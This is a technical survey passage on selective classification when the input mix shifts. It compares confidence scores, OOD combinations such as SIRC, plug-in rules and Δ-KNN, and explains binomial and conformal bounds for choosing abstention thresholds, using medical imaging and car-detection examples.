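S₁ is the largest softmax value or the negative entropy, and S₁ᵐᵃˣ is its highest possible value. S₂ measures how familiar the network's internal features are, whatever the predicted class. It can be the sum of the features' absolute values or the residual, the distance that ViM mainly measures. The constants come from in-distribution data only. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average of S₂, and b is one divided by that standard deviation.

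For most in-distribution inputs, the second factor is close to 1, so SIRC ranks them in almost the same order as S₁. The factor grows quickly when S₂ falls below a.

| Largest softmax value | Secondary score | SIRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 standard deviations below average | −0.084 |
| 0.90 | average | −0.105 |
| 0.95 | 5 standard deviations below average | −0.419 |

The very unfamiliar input with a softmax value of 0.95 drops well below the ordinary one with 0.90, as it should. But the equally unfamiliar input with a value of 0.99 still ranks above the ordinary one. An input with a softmax value of 0.9999 would fall below the ordinary one only if its S₂ were about ten standard deviations below average.

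The formula for η exposes the problem. The probability of an error is

1 − η = (1 − m + ρL) / (1 + ρL),

so unfamiliarity should add to the doubt in the numerator. SIRC multiplies the softmax score's doubt instead, and when that doubt is close to zero, multiplying it changes little. Narasimhan and colleagues note for this reason that SIRC does not have the form of the optimal rule. It is weakest on confident new-class inputs, which do the most damage at low coverage.

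Multiplication does have an advantage when the secondary score is poor. In *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, Xia and Bouganis (2024) tested several versions on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They set each threshold so that the network answered 95% of the inputs it would get right, then measured how many of the other inputs it also answered.

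| Inputs that the network should not answer | Entropy alone | SIRC with residual | SIRC with nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on known classes | 54% | 54% | 54% | 78% |
| New classes similar to known ones | 58% | 59% | 59% | 80% |
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 28% | 29% | 27% | 57% |
| Frames from colonoscopy videos | 18% | 18% | 15% | 45% |
| Textures | 31% | 16% | 17% | 8% |
| Random noise | 52% | 5% | 17% | 0% |

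ViM, which adds the residual to the energy, is best at rejecting textures and noise but accepts many more errors on known classes. SIRC detects those errors as well as entropy does and is much better than entropy at rejecting textures and noise. On inputs where the residual doesn't help, such as iNaturalist, SIRC performs almost as well as entropy. It doesn't improve on entropy for new classes that resemble the known ones.

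Since each secondary score helps with different inputs, Xia and Bouganis extended the method to several at once. SIRC+ multiplies one factor for each:

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · Πⱼ (1 + exp(−bⱼ(Sⱼ − aⱼ))).

The combined score falls if any one of the secondary scores responds to an unfamiliar input. SIRC+ with the feature sum, the residual and the nearest-neighbour distance improved on the entropy more consistently across new-class datasets than any version with one secondary score. It was slightly worse at detecting errors on known classes, because small disturbances from each factor add up.

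This protection has limits. When Heng and Soh used SIRC on CLIP to combine the largest softmax value with the feature sum, the average AURC over their seven tests was 0.148, against 0.084 for the softmax value alone. On EVA the figures were 0.059 and 0.054. These tests contained covariate shift but no new classes, so SIRC could offer little improvement. The increase on CLIP may be larger because the softmax values of different images are nearly equal, in which case 1 − S₁ hardly varies and the secondary score determines most of the order.

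### The plug-in rule: estimating both quantities

Narasimhan and colleagues start from the optimal rule and insert estimates of m and L. Let c be the cost of answering a new-class input, 1 − c the cost of an ordinary error, and π the in-distribution share. Their rule is to abstain when

(1 − c)(1 − m) + (c − λ(1 − π)) · L > λπ.

The user raises or lowers λ until the system abstains on the desired share of inputs. If c equals the new-class share 1 − π, the rule simplifies to

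(1 − m) + (1 − λ)ρL > λ,

which is the same as η < 1 − λ. With this cost, the plug-in rule produces the best order for the plain error rate. With a higher cost, it puts more weight on rejecting new classes.

In the simpler version, developers need only in-distribution data. They use the largest softmax value for m and any OOD score as an estimate of 1/L. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the resulting decisions can be than the best ones. The bound is proportional to the average error in the class probabilities plus the average error in the estimated probability of being in-distribution. An OOD score that ranks inputs well can therefore still lead to poor decisions if its values are far from 1/L.

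The other version estimates L with the help of unlabelled inputs from actual use:

1. Collect unlabelled inputs from the deployed system, some of which belong to new classes.
2. Train the classifier with an extra output that separates these inputs from the in-distribution training data. This output gives the ratio q(x) of their densities.
3. Average q over inputs that certainly do not resemble any new class. There the ratio equals the in-distribution share of the collected data, π_mix.
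4. Compute L(x) = (q(x) − π_mix) / (1 − π_mix).

For example, suppose 90% of the collected images are in-distribution. If a certain kind of image is three times as common among all the collected images as in the training data, then L = (3 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 21.

In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues used a random part of the in-distribution data in step 3. This is safe only if inputs from new classes rarely look like inputs from known classes. If many do, the estimate of π_mix is too high and the last step becomes unreliable, so the method may work poorly on the new classes that are hardest to detect.

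The next table gives their results for a small network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on equal numbers of in-distribution and new-class images. The figures are areas under a cost-weighted risk curve with c = 0.75, where lower is better. The last two columns are for the version that uses unlabelled data. The collected new-class images came either from a general set of photographs or from the same source as the test images.

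| New classes in the test | Largest softmax value | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, general collection | Plug-in, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| Resized scenes (LSUN) | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.218 |

The unlabelled data help in most rows, but the version with only in-distribution data does better on house numbers, which look nothing like the general collection. The last two columns also differ in the share of collected data that came from new classes, which was 90% in the general case and only 10% when the source matched the test. New classes that match the test can therefore help even when they are rare.

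The plug-in rule combines good estimates correctly, but its results on ImageNet depended heavily on the second score. With the residual, it was the best method on five of eight new-class datasets and worse than the largest softmax value alone on the other three. With the feature sum, it was worse than the softmax value on all eight. SIRC limits the damage from bad estimates. When photographs of celebrities were the new classes, for instance, the area was 0.337 for the plug-in rule and 0.248 for SIRC, both using the feature sum, and 0.241 for the softmax value alone.

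Li and colleagues later found much smaller benefits for both methods. On CIFAR-100 with new classes far from the training data, the largest softmax value had an AURC of 0.368, the plug-in rule with the residual 0.357, and the best version of SIRC 0.350. On ImageNet, no version of either method improved on the softmax value. This AURC weights every error equally and measures coverage over in-distribution inputs, so rejecting new classes affects it differently from the score in the earlier test. The plug-in rule with the feature sum performed almost the same as the softmax value on CIFAR-100. A mismatch of scale could explain this. If the feature sum is in the hundreds, treating it as 1/L makes L less than 0.01, which is too small to affect most decisions.

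### Comparing inputs with past successes and failures

Ordinary distance scores measure how close an input is to the training data as a whole. Heng and Soh instead compare its distance to examples that the classifier got right with its distance to examples that it got wrong. Their nearest-neighbour version, Δ-KNN, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training images and divide their features into a right set and a wrong set.
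2. For a new input, find the distances u₁ to u_k to its k nearest neighbours in the right set, and v₁ to v_k to those in the wrong set.
3. Compute the score (1/k) Σᵢ ln vᵢ − (1/k) Σᵢ ln uᵢ.
4. Add the logit gap, multiplied by a constant that gives the two scores a similar range.

If the typical distances are 0.5 to right examples and 0.8 to wrong ones, the score in step 3 is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.47. Nearest-neighbour distances give better density estimates as the training set grows, so the score approaches a quantity that ranks inputs in the same order as p_c / p_w.

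A second version, Δ-MDS, uses Mahalanobis distances from class centres, computed separately for the two sets. It gives the optimal order if the features of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions. Adding the two log-likelihood ratios in step 4 also requires the two scores to be independent given whether the answer is right. If the scores share some evidence, the sum counts it twice.

| Score | CLIP, average AURC | EVA, average AURC |
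|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Logit gap | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Δ-KNN with logit gap | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Δ-MDS with logit gap | 0.051 | 0.039 |

Separating the examples the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong cuts the AURC of the nearest-neighbour score by 40% on CLIP. This suggests that much of the weakness of distance scores comes from not accounting for the regions where the classifier performs badly. Δ-KNN alone is still slightly worse than the logit gap on both models. The best combination improves on the logit gap by 12% on CLIP and 6% on EVA. On product reviews with covariate shift, the best combination improves on the largest softmax value by only about 2%.

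The method does not need a huge labelled set. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the combined Δ-KNN score for CLIP had an AURC of 0.040 with all the labelled training images, 0.042 with a tenth of them and 0.046 with a hundredth. With a thousandth, roughly one image per class, it was no better than the logit gap. The size of the wrong set could be more limiting for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, because the set would contain very few examples. Using labelled images that the network was not trained on would avoid this problem.

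The larger gap between theory and practice concerns new classes. In the formula, p_w includes every input that the classifier gets wrong in use, but the wrong set contains only mistakes on training images. A strange image might lie at a distance of 2.0 from the nearest right examples and 2.1 from the nearest wrong ones. Its score is ln(2.1 / 2.0) = 0.05, so it ranks above an image that closely resembles known mistakes. An ordinary distance score would put it near the bottom. Heng and Soh report that their scores also performed best on datasets of new classes, so the effect may be modest in practice. But the estimates don't adapt to a larger share of new-class inputs, although the optimal order would.

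### Two scores with two thresholds

Li and colleagues keep the scores separate. Their system answers only if an OOD score reaches one threshold and a confidence score reaches another. They doubt that a single score is enough, but the derivation of η shows that one is enough in principle and gives the lowest risk at any coverage over all inputs. If the estimates of m and L are good, two thresholds can do worse than a single score, because the system answers an input that barely passes both tests but refuses one that narrowly fails the first and easily passes the second. Two thresholds are useful in practice because they don't require a common scale for the two scores, which was a difficulty for the plug-in rule.

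Li and colleagues define two "double scoring" (DS) measures to evaluate such systems. DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds can reach. DS-AURC is the area under the curve of the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds can reach at each coverage.

Under these definitions, adding a second score never makes the result worse, because one of the available pairs sets the OOD threshold so low that every input passes, leaving only the original confidence score. Even a random second score could only match or improve the result, and some pair would usually look better by chance. Suppose a hundred pairs at the same coverage each have a true selective risk of 20%, and each risk estimate uses 500 answers. If the estimates were independent, the lowest would be about 15.5% on average. The effect is smaller for real pairs because they share many answers, but an improvement in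 DS-AURC does not by itself show that the second score is useful.

Some of the improvements are too large for this to be a likely explanation. On CIFAR-100 with far new classes, adding a score called Gram to the largest softmax value lowered DS-AURC from 0.368 to 0.313, even though Gram on its own had an AURC of 0.549. A score that is useless for detecting ordinary errors can therefore still help when combined with one that detects them. With near new classes, the best added score lowered DS-AURC only from 0.202 to 0.196. A better training recipe, SURE+, which combines stronger image augmentation with averaging the network's weights, brought it to 0.173 with the softmax value alone.

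A more serious problem is that both measures use thresholds chosen with the test labels. Li and colleagues tested what happens without those labels, using the largest softmax value and ReAct, an OOD score that caps unusually large feature values. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images as new classes, then tested on CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives the F1 score as a percentage.

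| Scores | Thresholds from validation data | Thresholds from the test itself |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair is best in both columns, which supports using two scores. But its advantage over ReAct alone is only 1.1 points with validation thresholds, while the choice of thresholds changes the result by 5.9 points. ReAct with its best test threshold does much better than the pair with validation thresholds. The best softmax threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation data and 0.371 on the test data. This is one experiment with a large change in the new classes, but such changes are the reason for using an OOD score.

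DS-F1 therefore measures how well a pair of scores could perform if someone knew the test distribution. DS-AURC is even more optimistic because it allows a new choice of thresholds at every coverage. To estimate the performance a user will get, an evaluator should fix a rule for choosing both thresholds on separate data, apply it once for each target coverage, and plot the resulting risk and coverage on the test set.

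### What each method must know about the shift

| Method | Data it uses | What must hold in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained calibrator | labelled in-distribution inputs and labelled inputs from another source | the other source resembles the new one, and the mix is similar |
| SIRC and SIRC+ | in-distribution inputs | at least one secondary score is low on unfamiliar inputs |
| Plug-in rule, simple version | in-distribution inputs, the costs and the in-distribution share | the OOD score is close to the true density ratio |
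| Plug-in rule with unlabelled data | the same, plus unlabelled inputs from use | later new-class inputs resemble the collected ones |
| Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS | labelled training inputs | errors in use resemble errors on the training data |
| Two thresholds | validation data with some new classes | the thresholds suit the new classes that arrive |

Franc and colleagues also propose POSCOD, a method that uses an unlabelled mixture. This kind of data is often the easiest to get, since a hospital, for example, collects it every day without asking anyone for a diagnosis. Unlabelled images can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but they can't show whether the classifier is right about them. Images from a new scanner and images of an unknown disease may both be much more common in use than in the training data. The plug-in rule would treat both as new classes and abstain on many images from the new scanner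 that the classifier could have diagnosed correctly.

The hospital could tell the two cases apart with a few hundred labelled images collected during use. It could train a calibrator on the logit gap, a distance score and the scanner's name, weighting each source by its expected share of inputs. It should compare the result with the logit gap alone at the coverage it plans to use, because adding a distance score can introduce errors among the most confident answers, as it did for Gogulapati's network.

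The plug-in rule is easier to update if the mix later changes. It keeps m and L separate, so the hospital can insert the new value of ρ and recompute the order at once. A calibrator's predictions depend on the mix it was trained on, so the hospital would have to reweight the training examples and retrain it.

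## Setting a threshold when the mix may change

A hospital usually starts with a target, such as at most 5% wrong answers, and needs a threshold that meets it. A threshold that meets the target on a labelled sample can still miss it in use, because the sample may contain fewer errors than usual by chance, or later inputs may come from a different mix of sources. A statistical bound accounts for chance variation in the sample, but a changing mix requires either a threshold that works for every plausible mix or a way to detect the change.

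### Allowing for chance

The simplest method is to choose the loosest threshold whose error rate on the labelled sample is within the target. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tried this on simulated scores with 200 labelled inputs per trial and a 5% target. On new data the error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Searching through many thresholds tends to select one where the sample happens to contain few errors.

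Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. Suppose the classifier answers k labelled inputs at a given threshold and gets x of them wrong. The bound is the selective risk b at which x or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ˣ (k choose j) · bʲ (1 − b)ᵏ⁻ʲ = δ.

With δ = 5%, four errors in 200 answers give an observed risk of 2% and a bound of 4.5%, which meets a 5% target. A fifth error raises the bound to 5.2%, which does not. With no errors at all, the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵏ = δ, so meeting a target λ takes at least

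k = ln δ / ln(1 − λ)

answers. For λ = δ = 5%, that is 59.

Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the target on the sample by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeated halving, which tries about log₂ m thresholds in a sample of m inputs, and they divide δ by that number to compensate. With 1,000 inputs, the search tries ten thresholds, and the minimum number of error-free answers rises from 59 to 104. On CIFAR-10, they set thresholds using about 5,000 labelled photographs and δ = 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the remaining photographs and got 0.92% of its answers wrong.

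Their proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses earlier results to decide where to look next. Another procedure avoids this problem and does not divide δ. The evaluator lists candidate thresholds beforehand, tests them from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can select a threshold whose true risk is above the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses this procedure for a car detector. The list has to start at a threshold with enough answers to pass, and the search misses any looser threshold where the risk falls back below the target.

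### Why the binomial bound fails on weighted data

The binomial bound requires a sample with the same mix as the inputs the classifier will receive in deployment. If the sample has a different mix, weighting can correct the risk estimate, but a weighted sum of errors does not follow a binomial distribution.

Suppose the classifier makes five errors in 950 answers on ordinary images and two in 50 on blurred ones. If half of its answers in use will be on blurred images, the weighted risk is 2.3%. Treating this as 23 errors in 1,000 answers gives a bound of 3.2%, which is far too low because half of the estimate rests on only 50 images. Separate bounds with δ = 2.5% each are 1.2% for ordinary images and 13.7% for blurred ones, which give a bound of 7.5% for the mixture.

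An evaluator could draw a smaller sample with the expected mix and apply the binomial bound to it, but here that sample would contain only about 100 answers. Other bounds use all the data. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) replaces the count of errors with a weighted average, and its bound under covariate shift depends on the sum of the squared weights. A few very large weights can therefore make the bound too loose to be useful. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also allows weights, but its guarantee does not cover errors in estimating them. Capping large weights, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) does, makes the estimate more stable but can bias it.

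### One threshold for every mix of known sources

A threshold can meet the target without any knowledge of the weights. The mixture's selective risk is a weighted average of the risks on the separate sources, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

R(t) ≤ maxₖ rₖ(t).

If the risk at one threshold is at most 5% on images from each of two scanners, it is at most 5% on any mix of them, even one that changes every day.

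To check this, an evaluator can apply the binomial bound to each source at the same threshold and accept the threshold only if every source passes. The evaluator doesn't need to divide δ among the sources, because under a bad threshold at least one source has a risk above the target, and that source would have to pass by luck. Each source needs enough answers of its own, at least 59 for a 5% target and δ = 5%.

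Choosing a threshold for each source and deploying the strictest doesn't guarantee that every source meets the risk target, because selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Zhou and Wang tested this approach on simulated data with six groups, using three to set the threshold and the other three to test it. With a 10% risk target, a threshold set with a binomial bound on the pooled data missed the target in 27% of trials, although δ, the allowed failure probability, was 10%. The strictest group threshold missed it in only 1% of trials, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Part of this loss comes from having only 200 labelled inputs per group.

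The inequality also depends on each source staying the same. Patel and Jung derive a similar inequality for a detector's errors in different weather, and their "rain" label does not record how heavy the rain was. If the rain was mostly drizzle in the sample and mostly downpours in use, a good result on the sampled rain would guarantee little about the detector's errors in use.

### How many new-class inputs a threshold can tolerate

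The inequality doesn't help with new classes, because the risk on them is always 1. If the classifier answers any inputs from new classes at a given threshold, it misses the target on that source. Whether it meets the target on the mixture depends on the new-class share, w.

Let c₀ and e₀ be the shares of in-distribution inputs that the classifier answers and answers wrongly, and let c₁ be the share of new-class inputs that it answers. The mixture meets the target λ if

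(1 − w)e₀ + wc₁ ≤ λ[(1 − w)c₀ + wc₁].

Moving the new-class terms to the left gives

w(1 − λ)c₁ ≤ (1 − w)(λc₀ − e₀).

The quantity λc₀ − e₀ is the number of further errors, per in-distribution input, that the target would allow. Solving for w gives the largest tolerable share:

w* = (λc₀ − e₀) / ((λc₀ − e₀) + (1 − λ)c₁).

With c₀ = 0.8, e₀ = 0.008, c₁ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this is 0.032 / 0.127, or about 25%. At a 25% share, 750 of every 1,000 inputs would be in-distribution, and the classifier would answer 600 of them and get 6 wrong. It would also answer 25 of the other 250 and get them all wrong, for a total of 31 errors in 625 answers, just under 5%.

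The next table adds three other thresholds for the same hypothetical classifier.

| Threshold | c₀ | e₀ | c₁ | In-distribution risk | Tolerable new-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loose | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 4% |
| medium | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 25% |
| strict | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 38% |
| very strict | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.5% | 24% |

The very strict threshold can accept fewer new-class inputs than the strict one before risk exceeds the target, because it rejects most of the correct answers that would lower the error rate but still accepts most of the new-class inputs on which the classifier is confident. At the other extreme, if a threshold's in-distribution risk exactly equals the target, answering any new-class inputs pushes the risk above it.

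In the diagnostic example, even a small share of unknown diseases could push the disease classifier's risk above a 5% target. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier answered 434 of 500 images from its own hospital with 14 errors, and 73 of 400 from the other hospital with three. These are risks of 3.2% and 4.1%. If these estimates are accurate, any mix of the two hospitals would meet the target. But the classifier also answered 70% of the images of unknown diseases. To meet the target, unknown diseases could make up at most 2.3% of the images if all the others came from its own hospital, and only 0.2% if they all came from the other one. The actual share was 10%, far above both limits.

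When there are several known sources and their shares may change, the safe choice is to use the source with the smallest λc − e in the formula. Choosing c₁ is harder because it depends on which new classes arrive. For example, Li and colleagues' thresholds performed much worse when the new classes in the test data differed from those in the validation data.

### What happened to frozen thresholds

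Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, trained three networks to assign one of nine diagnoses to photographs of the back of the eye, and averaged their outputs. The training photographs came from two hospitals in Bangladesh. They set a threshold on the largest softmax value for 95% accuracy on validation data from the same collection, then applied it unchanged to test photographs from that collection and from two others, JSIEC and RFMiD.

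| Test photographs | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy without abstention | Largest coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 88% | 94.7% | 90.9% | 100% |
| JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% | 77.3% | 52% |
| RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% | 57.5% | 14% |

The small miss on the first row is within sampling error. On the other two collections, the selective risk was three times and nearly seven times the 5% target. Every photograph in these tests showed one of the nine known diagnoses, so new classes did not contribute to the failure. The classifier abstained more often on the unfamiliar photographs, but not nearly often enough to meet the target.

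The last column shows how much a better threshold could help. With labels from JSIEC, the hospital could reach 90% accuracy and still answer half of the photographs. On RFMiD it could answer only 14%, so the main problem there is the classifier and its score.

A threshold can also fail when the score separates right predictions from wrong ones as well as it did before. Patel and Jung's detector finds cars in laser scans of a road. At a threshold chosen in clear weather, an average of 9% of the accepted detections in each scan were wrong on clear-weather test data, compared with 17% in rain. The AUROC for separating right detections from wrong ones was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The error rate among accepted detections rose because wrong detections were more common in rain, at 42% of all detections compared with 33% in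 clear weather, and were distributed differently among the scans.

These figures describe particular scans, and the evidence about rain in general is much weaker. Consecutive scans show nearly the same scene, so Patel and Jung argue that each recording, not each scan, should count as one independent observation. Their test then needs at least 368 error-free recordings to establish an error limit of 1%, but the larger of their two datasets contained only 150 recordings. When they counted recordings, only 5 of their 240 comparisons gave a definite result, compared with 168 when they counted scans.

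### Noticing a changed mix without labels

Coverage is the simplest signal to monitor. In the fundus study, it fell from 88% to 67% and 59%, which would be obvious within a hundred photographs.

If there are only two possible sources, coverage even gives an estimate of their shares. In the example with c₀ = 0.8 and c₁ = 0.1, a coverage of C implies a new-class share of

w = (c₀ − C) / (c₀ − c₁).

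If the classifier answers 730 of 1,000 inputs, the estimated share is 10%, plus or minus about four percentage points. But coverage would also be 73% if 14% of the inputs came from a new scanner and the classifier answered only 30% of those. The hospital would then believe it was receiving unknown diseases when the classifier was actually abstaining unnecessarily on the new scanner's images.

Coverage can also rise as selective risk gets worse. In the two-source example, at the threshold where the classifier answers all inputs from B and only those from A that it gets right, raising B's share from 10% to 50% increases coverage from 91% to 95% and selective risk from 5.5% to 26%. A monitor should therefore react to rises in coverage as well as falls. It will still miss a new source that the classifier answers exactly as often as the old ones.

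Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, made coverage monitoring more sensitive by using several thresholds. Their method works in three steps:

1. Use a sample of ordinary inputs to compute a bound on coverage at each threshold, with a binomial calculation like the one for selective risk.
2. Measure coverage at the same thresholds in a window of recent inputs.
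3. Raise an alarm if the results violate the bounds.

In experiments with ImageNet photographs and artificial shifts, this method generally detected changes better than standard two-sample tests. It was also much faster, because it does not return to the original sample for each window.

An alarm of this kind shows that the inputs have changed, but not that errors have increased. For this reason, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) argue for predicting the classifier's failures directly in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*.

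Estimating the new shares may be more useful, because the hospital could use them in the mixture formulas to choose a new threshold. With several sources, it could count the inputs in each of several score bands and find the shares that best reproduce those counts. This works only if the sources have different score distributions and each source's inputs still resemble those in the sample.

The fundus study tested a related idea, correcting the classifier for changes in how common each disease is. The corrections used only unlabelled photographs and assumed that each disease looked the same in every collection, which is probably untrue when the camera changes. On JSIEC, they brought all eight classifiers and combinations closer to the ideal risk-coverage curve. On RFMiD, with the choice restricted to the diagnoses that occur there, they moved six of the eight further away. Sourav and colleagues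 conclude that the correction is not dependable.

An alarm is therefore best used as a reason to collect labels. Suppose the hospital checks 100 randomly chosen answers and treats ten or more errors as a failure. The check will detect a rise in selective risk to 15% about 94% of the time, and will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the risk is still 5%.

### What conformal methods guarantee under shift

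Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It uses labelled examples to set a threshold for excluding implausible labels, so that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the labelled examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from the same mix.

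The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so a system that answers only when the set contains one label can have an error rate above α on those answers. If α is 10% and half of the sets contain one label, up to 20% of the answers could be wrong.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* directly controls the risk among the inputs the classifier answers. Its method limits the average risk over repeated draws of labelled and new data, whereas the binomial method limits how often a chosen threshold misses the target. A user who will keep one threshold for a year may prefer the binomial guarantee. The conformal method also has a weighted version for covariate shift, which is still unusual for selective risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes earlier extensions of conformal risk control to shifted data as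 covering only non-selective quantities, and it claims no robustness to shift for its own method.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, assume that the test inputs come from the sampled sources in unknown proportions. They build a prediction set for each source and take the union. If each set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on its own source, the union does so on every mixture of the sources. This is the counterpart of the largest-risk inequality, and the hospital does not need to know which source an image came from. Taking the union makes the sets larger, so fewer inputs have a single possible label. To limit this, Yang and Jin learn a score for all sources together, which gave much smaller sets than the plain union in their experiments.

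New classes break the ordinary guarantee because a set of known labels cannot contain an unknown one. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that the probability of including the true label can fall short of 1 − α by as much as the new-class share. They add a "joker" to the set to represent all labels not yet seen. They decide when to include it by building on the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that the next label is new as the share of labelled examples whose label occurs exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 labelled images each show a disease that appears in no other image, the estimate is 3%.

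This could help a hospital estimate its new-class share, but only from a labelled sample of everything that arrives. A training set limited to a dozen common diseases has no labels that occur once, so the estimate would be zero however many patients arrive with unknown diseases. Xie and colleagues assume exchangeability, so their guarantee covers rare labels that the sample missed by chance, but not a new source that appears later.

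Zhou, Fathony and colleagues' method guarantees validity under an unknown shift, but it needs a small labelled sample from after the shift. They use part of the sample to train a second model that predicts where the old classifier fails, much like Kamath and colleagues' calibrator, and the rest to set the size of the prediction sets. The guarantee holds no matter how bad either model is, because the sizes are set using exchangeable data from the new population. If the mix changes again, the hospital needs another labelled sample.

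### A source absent from every sample

No method here can guarantee a low error rate on a source missing from its data. Weights cannot represent such a source, and a maximum over the sampled sources does not include it. An alarm may detect the source, but only if the source's scores differ enough from the usual ones.

Zhou and Wang tested this with a detector of AI-generated images, where every fake the system accepts as real is an error. They set thresholds using real images and fakes from four image generators, then tested them on real images and fakes from three others. With a 20% target, the binomial method never missed the target when the test contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It missed the target in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. A user could infer little about the next generator from the method's average failure rate over random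 choices of generators.

A worst-case assumption can still limit the damage from an unseen source. If the classifier answers every input from that source and gets them all wrong, then c₁ = 1. With c₀ = 0.8, e₀ = 0.008 and a 5% target, the source can make up at most 0.032 / 0.982, or about 3.3%, of all inputs. Below that share, the target holds whatever the new inputs look like, provided the other inputs behave as they did in the sample. Whether the share will stay below 3.3% is a judgement about the hospital's future patients, and it can't be determined from the existing samples.
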